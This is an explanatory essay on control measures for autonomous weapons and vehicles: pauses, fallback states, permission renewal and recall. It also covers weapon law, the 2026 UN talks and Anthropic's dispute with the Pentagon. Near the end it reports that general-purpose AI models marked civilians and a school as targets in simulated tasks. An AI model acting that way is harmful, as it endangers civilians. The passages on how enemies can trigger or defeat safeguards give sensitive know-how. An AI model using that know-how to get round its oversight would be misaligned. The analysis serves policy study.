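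A real armoured attack can also raise the average to 20 reports a minute, so the fleet would pause when the army needed it most. An enemy could also trigger a pause by setting out decoys. Designers can make the pause depend on better signs of a fault, such as several drones disagreeing about the same object, but identical drones with the same flaw will agree. They can also let a commander lift the pause, which works if the commander has information that the fleet doesn't.

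### Fallback states

Any safeguard that blocks a machine's action must substitute another. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest having it fly in a safe circle, which it can do only while it has fuel.

Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. A driver approaching at 108 kilometres per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 109 metres to stop. If a bend hides a stationary robotaxi until it is 80 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 73 kilometres per hour. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but the car must find the shoulder and cross a lane to reach it, perhaps using the same sensors whose failure made it need to stop.

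In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the engineering standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a fallback state. He would no longer class a car as able to handle its own failures if it waits for remote help by stopping in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. He also raises the possibility that a car's own safety checks might reject advice from remote staff. Waymo blamed its San Francisco stoppages on a backlog, but the possibility matters for any machine with a strict monitor, because escaping a bad position may require briefly breaking a limit.

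Disarming is a sensible fallback for a drone searching an empty valley for trucks, but a ship's automatic gun that disarms during a missile attack exposes the crew it was defending. Its designers might instead have it switch to a reduced mode that fires only at objects flying fast toward the ship, a rule that needs radar but no learned classification. Other fallbacks for drones also carry risks. A drone that returns home may lead the enemy to its operators, one that lands may give the enemy its software, and one that destroys itself may injure people below.

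The fallback also has to work when many machines need it at once. Suppose 60 drones receive the same fault warning and return to base with 20 minutes of battery left. If the base can land two drones a minute, 40 land in time and the other 20 crash. A test with five drones would not have revealed the problem.

Most of these choices assume that the machine detects its own failure. If it doesn't, a person has to send a recall signal. An enemy can jam that signal, and a drone that stops only when ordered to will then keep going. Designers can instead make the drone disarm unless it receives a new permission every five minutes. A flawed drone can then do harm for at most five minutes after its commander stops sending permissions, whether or not the enemy jams the link. But the enemy can then disarm the whole fleet, including the drones that work properly, by blocking permissions for five minutes.

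Designers can adjust the interval to suit the mission. A short interval is best where civilians are nearby and losing an attack matters little. A longer one may be justified against ships at sea, where there are fewer harmless objects to hit and the enemy is likely to jam.

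## Rules that limit unpredictable weapons

A drone that disarms itself unless its permission is renewed is a safeguard only if commanders have to use it. Law and military policy can require them to, and many of these rules depend on whether a commander can predict what the weapon will do.

### Why the law requires a forecast

The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as to any others. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists three duties that matter most here: the sides in a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Users of autonomous weapons don't choose the specific target, so they must meet these duties in advance.

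To comply with the rule of distinction, an attacker must predict what the weapon will hit. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so the attacker must also predict who else will be there. If a drone searches for four hours, a road that is empty at launch may have a market beside it by the time of the strike. Precautions include checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but nobody can do this once the drone has lost its link.

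A weapon can make mistakes and still be predictable. Suppose 50 civilian trucks are in the area, and the drone from the earlier example mislabels 2% of them in snow and 40% in mud. The commander should expect it to mislabel one truck in snow and 20 in mud. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of a thaw, the average is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 trucks

But 2.9 describes neither outcome, and he could not calculate it without tests in mud. The law sets no standard for how certain a forecast must be, but it bans attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

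Some autonomous weapons are more predictable than others. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes older defensive systems that fire only at simple targets, such as incoming shells, while the user stays nearby. The user can understand what might trigger the weapon, see when the surroundings change and switch the weapon off.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes

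Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules. In September 2026, Ukraine's delegate told UN talks that some states outside the protocol have effective reviews while some inside it have none, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

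Lawyers who review a learned controller depend on test results, which apply only to the software version and conditions tested. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), called for a new review after any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The United Kingdom preferred "material impact", a standard more familiar to the lawyers who do such reviews.

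Neither word solves the problem of small, frequent updates. Suppose a team retrains a drone's software every day, and each update raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points. No single update looks significant, but after 100 days the rate has risen from 2% to 12%. States could catch this increase by comparing each version with the one that lawyers last reviewed, instead of with the previous day's.

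The same draft also said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This rule would bar a drone from adding trucks to its list of permitted targets. It might not cover a drone whose list still contains only "armoured vehicle" but which has learned to apply that label to trucks.

When weapons are networked, it may also be unclear what the lawyers should review. The expert group's final text covers any combination of weapons and other components that can select and engage targets by itself. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, that such combinations may change from one attack to the next. If any of five sensors can feed any of four analysis programs, and each program can direct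 any of three weapons, there are 60 combinations to consider. A sensor that is not a weapon might also need a review because it could feed data to one. Sari thinks it is unclear whether the experts intended this.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, when deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike.

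The directive also sets standards for how the weapons perform:

- Realistic tests must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.
- Its design must minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.
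- The armed services must test changed software again to check that its safety features still work.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, first before formal development and again before fielding. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. The January 2023 version of the directive appears to be the latest, and Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, still cites it.

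These requirements address the right problems. Testing against an adaptive enemy, for example, could reveal weaknesses like the one the lying-down robot exploited. But the directive gives no number for "sufficient confidence", so one official could accept 300 clean missions while another demands 30,000. The policy also depends on how well people carry it out, and Congress's auditors found gaps in how some Pentagon AI projects apply the department's principles.

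### The UN text of September 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and adopted them by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the result is not binding.

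The July 2026 draft would have required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The adopted text omits this requirement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes this and other cuts to pressure from states including the United States and Russia.

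| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text, according to Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Required of the weapon's operation (July 2026) | No references |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both (December 2025) | No references |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations (December 2025) | No reference |
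| Applicable law | International law, in particular the laws of war (December 2025) | Only the laws of war |
| Human control | Needed to comply with the law (December 2025) | Still needed to comply with the law |

The debate over the missing words was partly technical. The British delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning. Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Singapore noted that other states had asked what standard a weapon would have to meet. The Pentagon's directive doesn't specify one either. Ukraine still wanted to keep predictability and reliability, because any responsible user would want them.

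Delegates also argued about testing. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to call for realistic simulations. The United Kingdom replied that simulations might be unnecessary if a state could establish a weapon's expected performance in some other way.

Part of the duty to forecast survived. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, presented its report at a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that measures to reduce risk rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement concerns the user's understanding, while the July wording would also have required states to ensure that the weapon behaved consistently enough to be understood.

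Under the December draft, states were to keep a weapon's effects foreseeable by limiting its types of targets, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of engagements it could make by itself. They were also to ensure that someone could deactivate it in time, or that it could deactivate or destroy itself. In den Bosch said that the adopted text specifies how people exercise control. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that control need not be constant or direct, and that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has already authorised.

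### The November conference

States met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so one objection can block a decision.

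The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to do so and will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the compromise a missed opportunity.

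### The case for new prohibitions

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all others. It derives the ban on unpredictable weapons from existing law. A weapon is indiscriminate when its user cannot anticipate and limit its effects, even if it happens to hit the right target.

The ban on targeting people goes further. In its working paper, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. This fits the technical evidence, since nobody can write a rule for which pixels show a surrender. The ICRC also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire these weapons.

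The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank remains military while a weapon searches for it, but the status of other objects can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus may be carrying soldiers when a commander sends a drone after it at nine o'clock, but its passengers may be civilians by the time the drone finds it at eleven.

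This restriction would make forecasts easier, but it would also have a military disadvantage. An army could not use an autonomous weapon against an ordinary truck carrying ammunition, even though a pilot could lawfully attack the same truck.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on weapons that people can't meaningfully control. Its best argument for a treaty is that national policies can't replace one. A government can rewrite its own policy or cut the staff who enforce it, and other governments can't check its reviews. Austria warned that differing national interpretations could weaken international law. Shared limits could also reduce the risk of escalation, because neither side can test its weapons against the other's secret software. States have acted early before, banning blinding laser weapons in 1995.

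A treaty would do less if the leading military powers stayed outside it. It would also be hard to verify, since a software update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside of a drone which software it will run in a war.

### The case for existing law

Russia's delegate said at the September meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. He wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Reuters reports that the United States and Russia both favour national guidelines over binding international rules, and that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment.

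The strongest case against new, detailed rules starts with existing law, which already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea needs different controls from a drone over a city, so a single detailed rule could be too strict for one and too loose for the other. Rules written around current technology could also become outdated, whereas a military can adapt its own tests as weapons change.

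Supporters of autonomous weapons can also argue that autonomy may reduce harm. Jamming can cut a piloted drone's link to its operator, and the drone may then crash into whatever is below. Suppose an army launches 100 piloted drones at armoured vehicles and the enemy jams 60, which crash. If 5% of the crashes hit civilians, that is three harmful crashes. If the other 40 drones hit 38 vehicles and two wrong targets, the army has caused unintended harm five times while destroying 38 vehicles, or about 13 times per 100 vehicles destroyed.

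Now suppose that 100 autonomous drones all get through and 10% hit the wrong target. They destroy 90 vehicles and make ten mistakes, or about 11 mistakes per 100 vehicles destroyed. The autonomous drones are twice as likely to choose the wrong target, yet they do slightly less unintended damage for each vehicle destroyed. But if a thaw raises their error rate to 40%, they make about 67 mistakes per 100.

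The argument can therefore be right in some conditions and badly wrong in others. It also depends on armies testing in the conditions they will fight in and acting on the results, and other states have to trust that they do.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon also argued about reliability with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability.

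The Pentagon insisted on terms that would allow every lawful use of Anthropic's AI. Its spokesman said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. When Anthropic did not accept those terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

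Amodei's claim is about general-purpose models, not the small recognition networks on most drones. It is plausible, because such models marked civilians and a school as targets in simulated tasks, but it is a company's statement rather than a test result. The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier setting the limits, so its reply did not depend on proving him wrong.

### What a perfectly reliable weapon would leave unsettled

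If a weapon always struck what fit its user's description and nothing else, Amodei's stated objection would no longer apply. Nobody would need to ask whether the weapon misidentifies fewer targets than a person does, and updates that kept it perfect would raise no concern about its recognition. The ban on unpredictable weapons would matter much less, although the user would still have to forecast who might be near the target.

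Even with a perfect weapon, proportionality would require someone to decide how much civilian harm a military gain can justify, and measuring accuracy can't answer that question. Such a weapon would also be more useful to a criminal or an abusive police force. Two of them on opposite sides of a border could still return each other's fire until the clash escalated.

UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called these weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". People who object to a machine taking a human life will still object if it makes fewer mistakes. Better test results also would not settle whether a treaty, a government or a company should set the limits.

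The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people rests on both kinds of argument. Software that reliably recognised surrender would weaken the argument about unlawful attacks, but not the one about police forces and armed groups.

Evidence could still narrow the disputes that depend on reliability, but states would have to share error rates for each condition, including how often a weapon flags harmless objects, and compare them with the error rates of people doing the same task. The United Kingdom supports a voluntary exchange of legal review practices. That would help other states judge how carefully a weapon was examined, but they would still need the test results to know how often it fails in conditions such as mud.
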